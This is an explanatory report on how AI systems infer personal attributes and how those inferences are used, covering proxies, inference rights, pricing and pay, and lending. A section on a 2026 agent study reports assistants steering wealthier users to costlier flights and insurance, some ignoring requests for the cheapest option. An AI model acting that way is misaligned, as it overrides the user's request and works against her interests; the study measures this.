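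Systems can also draw on material that the person neither wrote nor chose. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), researchers gave Google's Gemini the adverts that users had been shown online. It picked the right age group 41% of the time, against 21% for always guessing the most common group in the census, and its average error was less than one age group. It was right about employment 62% of the time, against 57% for the same kind of guess, and about political party 32% of the time, against 25% for human judges. An advertiser reaching millions of people could profit from guesses that are slightly better than chance, even though Gemini was wrong about users' age group and party more often than it was right.

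Accuracy also varies by attribute. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what chatbots told users about the users themselves. Inferences about where the user lived earned high marks in 67% of cases, compared with 45% for family composition.

A system can treat people differently without inferring any such attribute. Neplenbroek and colleagues also had three smaller models answer questions such as what starting salary to ask for, after different earlier conversations. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, but the average recommendation never differed by more than $883 between the most distinct social groups. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's age or gender did. A user might therefore get a lower figure because she had chatted about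 travel, and correcting her profile would not help, because the model may never have formed one.

### What remains when the field is gone

Organisations often respond to worries about sensitive data by deleting the sensitive field. This is less effective than it seems, because other data carry much of the same information. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy.

Suppose that past recruiters interviewed 30% of male applicants and 10% of equally qualified women. A developer trains a model to predict interviews and removes gender from the data. Women make up 95% of the applicants whose CVs mention a netball team and 10% of those whose CVs mention a rugby club. The past interview rate was therefore 11% for netball players and 28% for rugby players. The model will learn to score netball players lower because this improves its predictions, so it will reproduce the old preference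 without any record of gender. If the developer deleted netball as well, the model would rely on the next best clue.

Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removed every location, organisation, date, age and number it could detect. GPT-4 could still infer location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest items, where people had stated their details openly, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, where the clues lay in context and turns of phrase.

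*Beyond PII* (2025) found the same weakness in browser extensions that warn people before they send personal details to a chatbot. An extension can highlight a city's name, but it tends to miss a description of a landmark found only in that city.

Writing style can matter more than an explicit label. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 1,034 prompts, each written in one style typical of men and one typical of women, and signed them with male or female names. A simple classifier using a language model's internal numbers could identify the style with 99% accuracy, but the gender of the name with at most 72%. Removing the signature would therefore leave the stronger clue in place. A woman who writes in a style typical of men would also give a misleading clue without having any reason to suspect it.

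### Information that only the other side holds

*Inverse Privacy* (Gurevich, Hudis and Wing, 2015) calls an item of personal information *inversely private* if some other party has access to it and the person does not, as with the employee's false label. The opposite case is directly private information, such as a diary that nobody else can read. Information that the person shares with a few parties is partially private, and the rest is public. These categories cover only recorded information that identifies the person and relates to their dealings with an institution.

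Most inversely private information, which an institution has about a person but the person does not, starts as information they shared and not from spying. When a shopper leaves the supermarket, she and the shop both know what she bought. A year later she has forgotten, but the shop still has the list, because institutions keep better records than people do. Institutions also produce new information by analyzing their records, such as an estimate of her income or health.

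Gurevich and colleagues propose that people should be entitled to see their own information by default, and that anyone who wants an exception should have to justify it. Their best examples are purchase records. A shopper could have kept her receipts, so giving her the list is unlikely to hurt anyone. The argument is weaker for inferences, which she never had and which might reveal something about the company's methods. Gurevich and colleagues accept that some derived information may be too sensitive to share, but they would still require the company to justify withholding it.

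They also expected competition to solve the problem, because customers would prefer companies that share data back. That might work for a supermarket, but Mary Louis was not SafeRent's customer, so she could not switch to a competitor.

A person who can see an inference may still be unable to check it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 law review article, Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish verifiable inferences from unverifiable ones. A person can confirm or deny an estimate of her income. She cannot verify the label "high-risk borrower", which is a judgement, or a forecast that she will apply for a mortgage within two years, which is not yet true or false. To use a right to correct personal data, she must be able to show that the record is wrong. European privacy regulators have suggested that a patient whose profile predicts heart disease could add her own information to it.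 This might improve the prediction, but the company would still decide whether to revise it.

### A right to reasonable inferences

People often cannot disprove an inference, so Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right that would make companies justify "high-risk" inferences first. These are inferences that invade privacy, damage reputation, or inform important decisions even though nobody can readily verify them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2018), a short summary of the proposal, mentions inferring susceptibility to depression from social media use and using Facebook data to decide who is eligible for a loan.

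Before using such an inference widely, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. In the case of the software that looks for job-seekers, days off may reflect an employee's illness or a child's, which many people would consider an unacceptable basis. Job-hunting might be relevant to planning recruitment but not to deciding who deserves a bonus. The employer would also have to show that it had tested the 69% figure, and doing so could reveal the overlap between the signals.

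Even a well-justified inference would be false for 31 of the 100 employees. The justification concerns the method, so no employee could learn from it whether the label was true of her. The proposal therefore adds a right to challenge an inference afterwards. An employee could use that right to explain her days off, though she would find it hard to prove that she was not looking for another job.

The main legal obstacle is the European Court of Justice's narrow view of data protection law. In the *Nowak* case, about an exam candidate's script, the court treated the examiner's comments as personal data but held that objections to them belonged in a challenge to the marking. By this reasoning, data protection law governs what goes into an evaluation, while employment or lending law should decide whether the evaluation was sound. This view has some merit, because lending specialists know more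 about what makes a loan decision reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that a challenge succeeds only if the decision breaks some standard, and that no standard exists for many private decisions.

Companies could also invoke trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Trade secrecy seems the weakest objection to the reliability requirement, since a company can publish error rates without publishing its model. Freedom of expression is a deeper problem, because people and firms form opinions about others all the time, and Wachter and Mittelstadt want a "right on how to be seen". Limiting the right to high-risk inferences helps, but the article is not quite clear about which inferences qualify. In some places an inference seems to qualify if it is either invasive or hard to verify, and in others it seems to need to be both. The looser reading would cover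 many ordinary business judgements.

### Showing users a chatbot's picture of them

Researchers have tried to show chatbot users what the system infers about them during a conversation. A language model turns the conversation into long lists of numbers, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to predict something from those numbers, such as the user's age. In 2024 Chen and colleagues used probes to build a dashboard that showed a chatbot's apparent estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them.

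The dashboard's probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but they were tested on conversations in which language models played the users. Fernanda Viégas, one of the dashboard's creators, questioned such scores in a talk (Viegas 2024). If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies her as wealthy, but it may be detecting her words rather than any inference the chatbot has made about her.

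*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the wording alone, without the chatbot's internal numbers. They scored almost as well as the probes or slightly better, with 98% for age (probes 98%), 92% for gender (94%), 97% for education (96%) and 96% for socioeconomic status (97%). A high probe score therefore cannot establish that the chatbot has a picture of its user, though it may have one.

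A better test is to change the model's supposed picture of the user and see whether its answers change. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation. They then compressed the model's internal numbers into a list of 128, training the compression so that a second copy of the model, given the list but not the conversation, would give the same answers. Altering the list should then alter what the model assumes. In Llama 3.1, altering it for one attribute flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. It also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so a user who corrected her age this way might unknowingly change what the chatbot assumes about her income.

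Holmov and colleagues measured how well they could read what a chatbot had inferred about a user, whether or not the inference was true. A dashboard should show these inferences, because users need to see the chatbot's mistakes to correct them. Probes trained on openly stated details scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar text but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where the new method scored about 0.7. The new method is clearly better but still makes many errors, so a user who is wrongly labeled "low income" on her screen cannot tell whether the chatbot made the mistake or the display misread the chatbot. Choi and colleagues instead trained a second language model to describe in free text what the chatbot has inferred about the user.

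*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror, which would let users suppress one of the model's assumptions about them and compare the responses before and after. They could then see whether the assumption affects the advice they get, a comparison Chad Markey could not make with his residency applications.

She would still depend on the provider for an honest display. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), which tested a display of a chatbot's own behaviour, warns that a provider could falsify such a display to make its product look safer. Providers may have an incentive to do so. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), showing people the predicted personality traits of chatbots they were designing increased their trust but did not change how they revised their designs. These people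 misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that their instructions would produce.

All these displays are meant for the user. When an employer uses a language model to score a CV, the user is the employer, so the applicant would learn nothing from a dashboard unless the employer told her what it showed about her.

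## How can a system use what it infers against a person's interests?

Software can harm an employee by wrongly labeling her as likely to leave, but correct inferences can also cost people money. If a shop works out the most a customer would pay, it can charge her that price. A company can likewise offer a worker only the lowest pay it has worked out he would accept.

Economists call it personalised pricing when a seller bases a customer's price on what it knows or infers about her, and American lawmakers mostly call it surveillance pricing. Mondaq's *Surveillance Pricing* distinguishes it from dynamic pricing, in which prices change with demand, stock or the time of day, regardless of who is buying.

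### Three buyers

Suppose three people want the same item, which costs the seller nothing to supply. Anna would pay up to 100, Bill up to 70 and Carl up to 30. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price will choose 70, because two sales at 70 bring in 140, compared with 100 at a price of 100 and 90 at a price of 30. Anna gains 30, the difference between her limit and the price. Bill pays his limit and gains nothing, and Carl goes without.

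If a seller knows the most each buyer would pay, it can charge Anna 100, Bill 70 and Carl 30. It earns 200 and all three get the item, but no buyer gains anything from the trade.

The case for personalised pricing is that it wastes less. The seller and the buyers together gain 170 with one price and 200 with personal prices, because Carl now gets something he values at 30. ConsumerAffairs' *States move to curb ‘surveillance pricing’ as consumer concerns grow* reports that industry groups similarly argue that flexible prices let them offer discounts to price-sensitive customers, and that some economists warn that broad restrictions could eliminate such discounts.

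The objection to this pricing is that the seller gets the gain. Carl pays all that the item is worth to him, so he is no better off than when he went without it. The seller takes the extra 30 that his purchase creates, as well as Anna's 30.

Real sellers know less than this, and it matters a great deal which part they know.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller earns | Buyers gain | Who buys |
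|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 70 for everyone | 140 | 30 | Anna, Bill |
| Which buyer is Carl | 30 for Carl, 70 for the others | 170 | 30 | All three |
| Which buyer is Anna | 100 for Anna, 70 for the others | 170 | 0 | Anna, Bill |
| Everyone's limit | 100, 70 and 30 | 200 | 0 | All three |

Recognising Carl works like a student discount, which brings in a new customer at nobody's expense. Recognising Anna only transfers 30 from her to the seller. The seller earns 170 either way, so it has no financial reason to prefer the kind of inference that helps buyers.

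People will pay more when they are desperate, so a system that sets personal prices may charge Anna more even if she is poor. Such prices therefore don't reliably redistribute money from rich to poor. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged customers more when their phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way of getting home.

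Competition could protect the buyer. If she knew that another seller offered the item at 40 and had time to buy it there, she would not pay 100. But she sees only the price of 100 and can't tell whether the seller charges everyone that much or has singled her out, so she may not think of looking elsewhere.

### Prices that differ and prices that follow the person

The evidence that companies can set personal prices is much stronger than the evidence that they do. In January 2025 the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, published its staff's early findings from a study of surveillance pricing (FTC, 2025). MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025) reports that the staff found a person's precise location and browsing history can influence the price she gets, and that companies can also track her mouse movements and the products she leaves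 unbought in an online basket.

The information came from Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey (Today's General Counsel, *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers*, 2025). These companies provide pricing tools to other businesses, so the findings concern what the tools can do. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, noted that the staff paper discussed only hypothetical uses. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to release it. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson complained that, just before a change of president, the majority had rushed out what staff had gleaned from a couple of months of documents.

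He had a point about the evidence, which didn't establish that any particular shop had charged a particular customer more. The FTC may still find out whether this happened. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to raise prices or lower pay. These companies deal with customers directly and should know what they charged.

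*Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a September 2025 test of prices on the American grocery app Instacart. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked on it with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a journalism non-profit. In five sessions, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from one named store into their baskets at the same time, took screenshots of the prices, and stopped before paying. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied records complete enough to use.

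About 74% of the products checked on Instacart had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest averaged 13% above the lowest. At one Safeway store in Washington, different shoppers saw a dozen eggs priced at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%, which Groundwork Collaborative converted into $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure compares a household that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart randomly regroups its customers for each test, most of the difference will cancel out over a year.

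The researchers then checked whether prices depended on who was shopping. They compared what people paid by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. In one session, 14 of the shoppers sat in the same conference room and their prices varied just as much, so physical location did not explain the variation. Nearly all the shoppers at a Target store in Minnesota fell into one of seven groups, and shoppers in the same group saw identical prices on every product.

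This is what one would expect if Instacart had assigned shoppers to test groups at random, as it said it had. The company told the researchers that it used no personal or demographic data in the price tests, and according to Fortune (2025) it rejected the terms "dynamic pricing" and "surveillance pricing" for them. The results don't rule out personalisation, because the tests averaged fewer than 40 shoppers with usable data per store and the researchers could not see what Instacart knew about each of them. The company has advertised that it can use household income and purchase history in pricing experiments, and it acknowledged that food brands may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount. But the prices in this test provide no evidence that Instacart guessed what each shopper could afford.

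Random price tests can still work against customers. The seller in the example might start by charging everyone 30 because it doesn't know what anyone would pay. If it then tries higher prices on a few people at random, it will discover that 70 brings in more. When it raises the price to 70 for everyone, the buyers' total gain falls from 110 to 30 and Carl no longer buys, although the seller never learned anything about him. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", so shoppers had no chance to object or shop elsewhere during it.

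The researchers also found that everyone at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some people and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. The same price therefore looked like a better bargain to some people than to others.

Instacart stopped the price tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the results came out. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and brands can still use the platform to test different promotions on different customers. Promotions can reproduce fully personalised prices. If the seller in the example sets a list price of 100 and gives Bill 30 off and Carl 70 off, Bill pays 70 and Carl pays 30, just as they would under personalised pricing.

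A San Francisco news outlet tried a more direct test in 2025, as Smalley recounts. Its reporter changed a web browser's location and found that hotel booking sites quoted higher prices for the same New York rooms when the browser appeared to be in San Francisco than when it appeared to be in Phoenix. One reporter's searches are a small sample, but changing one thing at a time is the right method. Location is also about the easiest characteristic to fake, and an outsider would find it much harder to fake ten years of purchases.

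### Bans with room for discounts

American states and cities have begun to legislate without waiting for better evidence. Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers to post a notice when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. Sellers don't have to disclose which data they used or whether it raised or lowered the price, so Anna and Carl would see the same notice.

Several states have since passed outright bans. Maryland has barred large food shops and food delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular consumer more for food since 1 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. Connecticut's ban for retailers and delivery services starts on 1 July 2027. Other businesses there will have to tell online customers when personal data has increased a price, which is more useful to Anna than New York's wording. New Jersey's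 ban, which covers groceries and other goods, takes effect on 1 August 2027, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*.

New York's legislature passed a wider ban in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by late November. Seattle adopted a ban in October. New York City's council passed one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, and it will take effect a year after the mayor signs it.

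Lawmakers want to keep student discounts and loyalty schemes, so these laws contain exceptions for discounts. Sellers could use a broad exception to return to personal prices, as described above, and New York City's council tried to write a narrower one. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that a shop may base a discount on a customer's purchases from that shop, but may not combine them with browsing records or data bought from elsewhere. A customer can claim a discount as a veteran or a teacher, but the shop may not infer that she is one. The rule makes it harder to estimate precisely the most she would pay, though ten years of purchases from a single shop may still reveal a lot.

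### What drivers will accept

A company that sets pay can use what it infers about workers to offer each one the least they would accept. If it knows that one driver would do a trip for £8 and another wouldn't do it for less than £12, it can offer them exactly those amounts. Uber sets both the fare and the driver's pay, so in principle it could profit from what it knows about both the passenger and the driver.

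Uber drivers in Britain used to be able to work out the company's share of a fare, because the fare depended on time and distance and Uber kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. Fares and drivers' pay now vary separately from trip to trip, partly because of factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid, and it forbids them to ask.

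Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got round this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data that 258 drivers had requested from Uber under data protection law. The drivers made their requests through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. With some reconstruction, the Oxford researchers could match most fares to the pay for the same trip, except for a gap of about a year before the change.

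On average, Uber still kept 25% of a fare after the change, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips it kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. After paying drivers, Uber had £11.70 left for each hour a driver spent on trips, up 38% from £8.47.

Uber can earn much more while its average percentage cut stays the same by taking a larger percentage of more expensive fares. For example, if it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, which is 34%. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the records, with Uber taking its largest cuts on the most expensive trips. Under the old fixed percentage, drivers automatically earned more when passengers paid more, which is no longer true.

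Drivers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for a job, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Excluding waiting time, it fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss seems to come from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Drivers at their workshop complained that Uber had recruited many new people, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any method of setting pay. The 258 drivers also volunteered, from a workforce of about 100,000, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. *FairFare* (2025), an American project, found that Uber took a similar share, 30% overall, across 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, but the researchers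 could not separate the years before and after Uber changed its pricing.

Uber told the BBC that some of the Oxford claims were "totally false" and that it did not recognise the figures. According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that the percentage it keeps had been stable for several years when averaged over a week, and that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip. The study also found a stable average. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes Uber's further argument that British drivers took home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier. That total could have grown because there were more drivers, so it does not show how hourly pay changed.

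None of these figures shows that Uber pays people according to what it has inferred about them individually. The best clue comes from Binns and colleagues, who trained a statistical model on more than 60 details of each trip, such as its length and the time of day, to see whether one year's trips could predict the next year's pay. A model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well. A model trained on 2022 data predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have, which suggests that drivers' sense of which jobs were worth taking had become unreliable too. But a model trained on 2023 data explained about 89% of the variation in 2024 pay.

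Trip details explain most of the variation in pay under the new rule, which leaves less room for personal adjustments than some drivers suspect. There is still enough room, because long trips pay so much more than short ones that length alone explains much of the variation. Uber could pay 5% less to drivers who never refuse an offer, and the difference would easily be hidden in the 11% of the variation that remains unexplained.

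The drivers whose hourly pay held up had accepted a slightly larger share of offers than the others. This could happen even if Uber paid compliant drivers less per trip, because drivers who accept more offers spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay.

According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, Worker Info Exchange is leading a claim in Amsterdam on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain. The group alleges that Uber unlawfully uses profiles of drivers to set their pay. Drivers say the app has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber's chief executive once told investors that the company wanted to target trips to drivers based on "behavioral patterns that they're showing us".

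Uber replies that it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use drivers' history of accepting or refusing trips to personalise offers. The chief executive's remark fits either account, because a company can learn that a driver likes airport runs and send him more of them without paying him less for each. Two drivers who compare their phones may find different offers for the same job but, as with the eggs, the difference alone would not show whether something about them caused it.

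### An assistant that knows what its user earns

Drivers know that Uber has its own interests, but people who connect a personal AI agent to their email and accounts expect it to act for them, as it is supposed to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents use what they learn about a user's wealth when they recommend purchases.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex. Each was either well off or struggling in each of five respects: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 32 users covered every combination once, so every rich Alex had a poor counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood.

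The agents recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Each catalogue had 200 options with fixed prices, and the flights cost between $91 and $883. Rich and poor users made identical requests. An agent answered each request with five recommendations, and the researchers recorded their average price. The researchers also varied the wording of the request and how much personal information the agent could look up. They tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, in about 325,000 runs altogether.

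Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every category for which they produced reliable results. When the user's whole profile was available, the largest gaps came from Claude Opus 4.8, which recommended rich users flights that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users, and insurance that cost $284 more a month. Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour *adversarial delegation*, in which an agent uses what it knows about a user's finances to steer the user's choices when the user hasn't asked it to. Despite the name, they do not assume that a model intends anything.

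The adviser in the example favours plan B because of a commission, but these agents received no commission and their instructions did not mention the user's wealth. The researchers do not explain what causes the habit. Access to the user's finances alone does not explain it, because GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs and still showed a flight gap of only $13.

### Which way the agents lean

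A gap between rich and poor users could come from saving poor users money, selling more to rich ones, or both. To separate these effects, Priyanshu and colleagues compared each group with runs in which the agent had no personal information. For flights, personal information raised the average price by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it added $172 a month for rich users and took off $14 for poor users, though the $14 saving was too small to distinguish from zero.

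The contrast was sharper when users asked for a flight or a plan without mentioning price. Recommendations for rich users moved up the price ranking by about 36 places in 100, while those for poor users moved down by about two. Doctoral programmes showed the opposite pattern, with a larger shift towards cheaper options for poor users than for rich ones.

The asymmetry is consistent with agents upselling people who seem to have money, but part of it may have a more ordinary explanation. If an agent already recommends fairly cheap flights when it has no information about the user, it can recommend much more expensive flights to a rich user but only slightly cheaper ones to a poor user.

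Priyanshu and colleagues warn that a price gap alone does not prove harm. A rich traveller may want a better seat, and an assistant that kept offering her the cheapest flight with two stops would be irritating. One could argue the reverse about insurance. The agents tended to give rich users plans with low deductibles, the amounts a patient pays before the insurer contributes. But a rich person can pay a large bill out of savings, so a cheap plan with a high deductible might suit her, while a poor person might badly need the protection. We therefore can't tell from the price gap which users got good advice.

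### Asking for the cheapest flight

The researchers therefore also had users ask for the cheapest option. This is a much better test because the right answer depends only on the catalogue. A user's income can't change which flights are cheapest, so rich and poor users should get the same five recommendations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $128 to poor users who asked for the cheapest, and $336 to rich users who asked for the same thing. The $128 average shows that much cheaper flights were available. The models' responses to rich users rarely mentioned weighing price against anything else, so a user who trusted the answer would have had no reason to suspect that she could pay less.

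The gap was much smaller for the two other models with detailed results. When the user asked for the cheapest flight, it was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with averages of $107 and $198 across all kinds of request. Asking for the cheapest flight therefore removed most of the gap in both models, although the paper describes such instructions as having relatively little impact. Gaps of about $20 are also close to what chance can produce in this experiment. The clearest evidence that an agent disregards its user's request therefore comes from one model choosing flights.

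Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking for the "cheapest" one. With the price limit, the gap nearly vanished for most of the more capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model that has inferred a user's wealth may interpret "cheapest" as cheap for someone like that user, which is harder to do with "$200".

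### Hiding the data

A user who objects to this might try to withhold some information. The researchers simulated a privacy setting that blocked one of the five attributes at a time. The table shows the gap between rich and poor users for four of the models.

| Model and purchase | Full profile | Finances hidden | Job hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, flights | $198 | $4 | $224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, flights | $177 | $17 | $197 |
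| GPT-5, flights | $107 | −$11 | $117 |
| GPT-5.5, flights | $92 | −$1 | $123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, insurance (monthly) | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, insurance (monthly) | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| GPT-5, insurance (monthly) | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5, insurance (monthly) | $122 | −$14 | $171 |

Hiding the finances removed the gap almost completely. The design of the experiment made this nearly inevitable, so it is weak evidence for the value of privacy settings. Each rich Alex has a poor counterpart who is identical in the four other respects, so once the finances are hidden, the agent sees the same information about both. Any remaining gap is due to chance. The flight gaps in this condition, which ranged from −$11 to $17 across all 13 models, are therefore a useful measure of how large a gap chance alone can produce.

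Outside the laboratory, an agent that could not see a user's bank balance could still estimate it from her job and address. The experiment could not detect this because it made surgeons and shop assistants equally likely to be rich. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding individual items of information is not enough to protect people. They are probably right, but their result for hidden finances is not evidence either way.

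Hiding the job widened the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models and increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. This is probably because the job had been offsetting other evidence. For example, an executive in financial trouble gives an agent mixed evidence, but when her job is hidden, the agent has only evidence of the trouble. Hiding health, however, slightly narrowed the flight gap in 10 of the 13 models.

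The same thing happened when agents had no profile and had to work from an inbox of ten emails, two about each attribute. The subject lines were the same for everyone, but the contents differed. The email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for a rich user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. Agents that could see only the subject lines showed no gap. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from $175 to $91, and when limited to two emails, it opened the two about money in 97% of runs. A user who limits how much her agent may read could therefore be steered more.

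The experiment was also limited because its users were all extreme cases, and each made a single request and never replied. Real users might object to a $600 ticket and get a cheaper one. But an assistant that remembers months of conversations would know far more about its user than one that had read only ten emails.

The user of an assistant can run a simple check that isn't available to someone scored by a landlord's software. She can make the same request in a session without access to her email or profile, as the researchers did for their comparison, and see whether the recommendations get cheaper. One pair of answers is weak evidence because the models' answers vary from run to run, but if she finds a cheaper flight that meets her needs, she saves money whatever the reason for the difference.

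Sellers might learn to take advantage of agents like these. The seller in the three-buyer example could offer three nearly identical versions of its item at 30, 70 and 100. If Anna's agent picks the most expensive version because she seems able to afford it, Bill's agent picks the middle one and Carl's picks the cheapest, the seller earns 200 without knowing anything about them. A ban on charging people different prices for the same goods would do little to prevent this, because each version would have the same price for everybody.

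## Why can operators and regulators not simply check the decisions?

Operators and regulators see far more than applicants do, including the records of thousands of past decisions, but those records don't show what rejected applicants would have done if accepted. A user who distrusts her shopping agent can repeat a flight search without her profile and compare the results, but a lender would have to lend the money to find out whether a refused applicant would have paid it back. The usual substitutes for this missing evidence, a human reviewer or an explanation of each decision, are less reliable than they look.

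### The loans that nobody made

Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants, and 7 of them default. The lender knows that one in ten of its approvals was a mistake, but it doesn't know how many of the 30 people it refused would have repaid. If 20 of them would have repaid, it turned away 20 of the 83 good payers who applied, or 24%. If only 5 would have repaid, it turned away 5 of 68, or 7%. The lender's records would be identical in both cases, so even a regulator who obtained every file could not tell which was true.

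The decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper of that name by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the two kinds of error hurt different parties. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and records the loss, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant and leaves no record of the error. A lender that learns only from its records will therefore keep correcting the errors that lead to defaults and have no evidence of its wrongful refusals.

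D'Amour ran into the problem while advising a company that wanted software to help decide on small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved, so it could check the software's decisions where the software was stricter than the officers but not where it was more lenient. Suppose a new model would approve 75 of the 100 applicants in the example, 60 whom the lender had approved and 15 whom it had refused. If 4 of the 60 defaulted, the new model's default rate could be anywhere from about 5% (4 of 75) to about 25% (19 of 75). The old rule's default rate was 10%, so the lender can't tell which is better.

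The easiest way to test a credit model is to use only people who got loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair credit algorithms are for applicants as a whole. Lenders also use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, for example by extrapolating from approved ones (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021).

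These estimates go wrong if the people who made the old decisions knew something that isn't in the files, a problem that *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) tries to address. Two applicants may have the same income and debts, but one told the loan officer on the phone that he was about to lose his job. The officer refused him and approved the other, who repaid, but on paper the two applicants look the same. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, its method has to assume that the files contain everything relevant to the old decisions and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A hard threshold violates the second assumption, because a landlord that rejects everyone who scores below 443 can't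 learn how tenants who score 324, as Mary Louis did, would turn out.

### Learning about the people who were refused

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. The lender in the example could lend to 10 of the 30 this way. It should then expect six or seven to repay if 20 of the 30 are good payers, and one or two if only 5 are. Even this small test would probably show which number is closer to the truth, though the lender should expect between three and eight defaults.

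*Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that did something similar. Its scoring model sorted applicants for three-month business loans into creditworthy, uncreditworthy and marginal, and the lender approved marginal applicants at random with a preset probability. This limits the losses, but applicants whom the model wrongly labels uncreditworthy still never get a loan, so the lender can't discover those mistakes. Courts could hardly use this method, because they would have to release some defendants at random.

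Another remedy is to compare reviewers who approve different shares of applicants. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 100 applicants to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 70, of whom 63 repay. The lenient officer approves 90, of whom 73 repay. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of good payers. The lenient officer's group contains between 73 and 83, depending on how many of the 10 people she refused would have repaid. If the strict officer's group contains the same number, he turned away between 10 and 20 good payers, or 14% to 24% of the good payers in his group. Based on his records alone, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 32%. Real comparisons need many more cases, since two random groups of 100 can easily differ by a few good payers.

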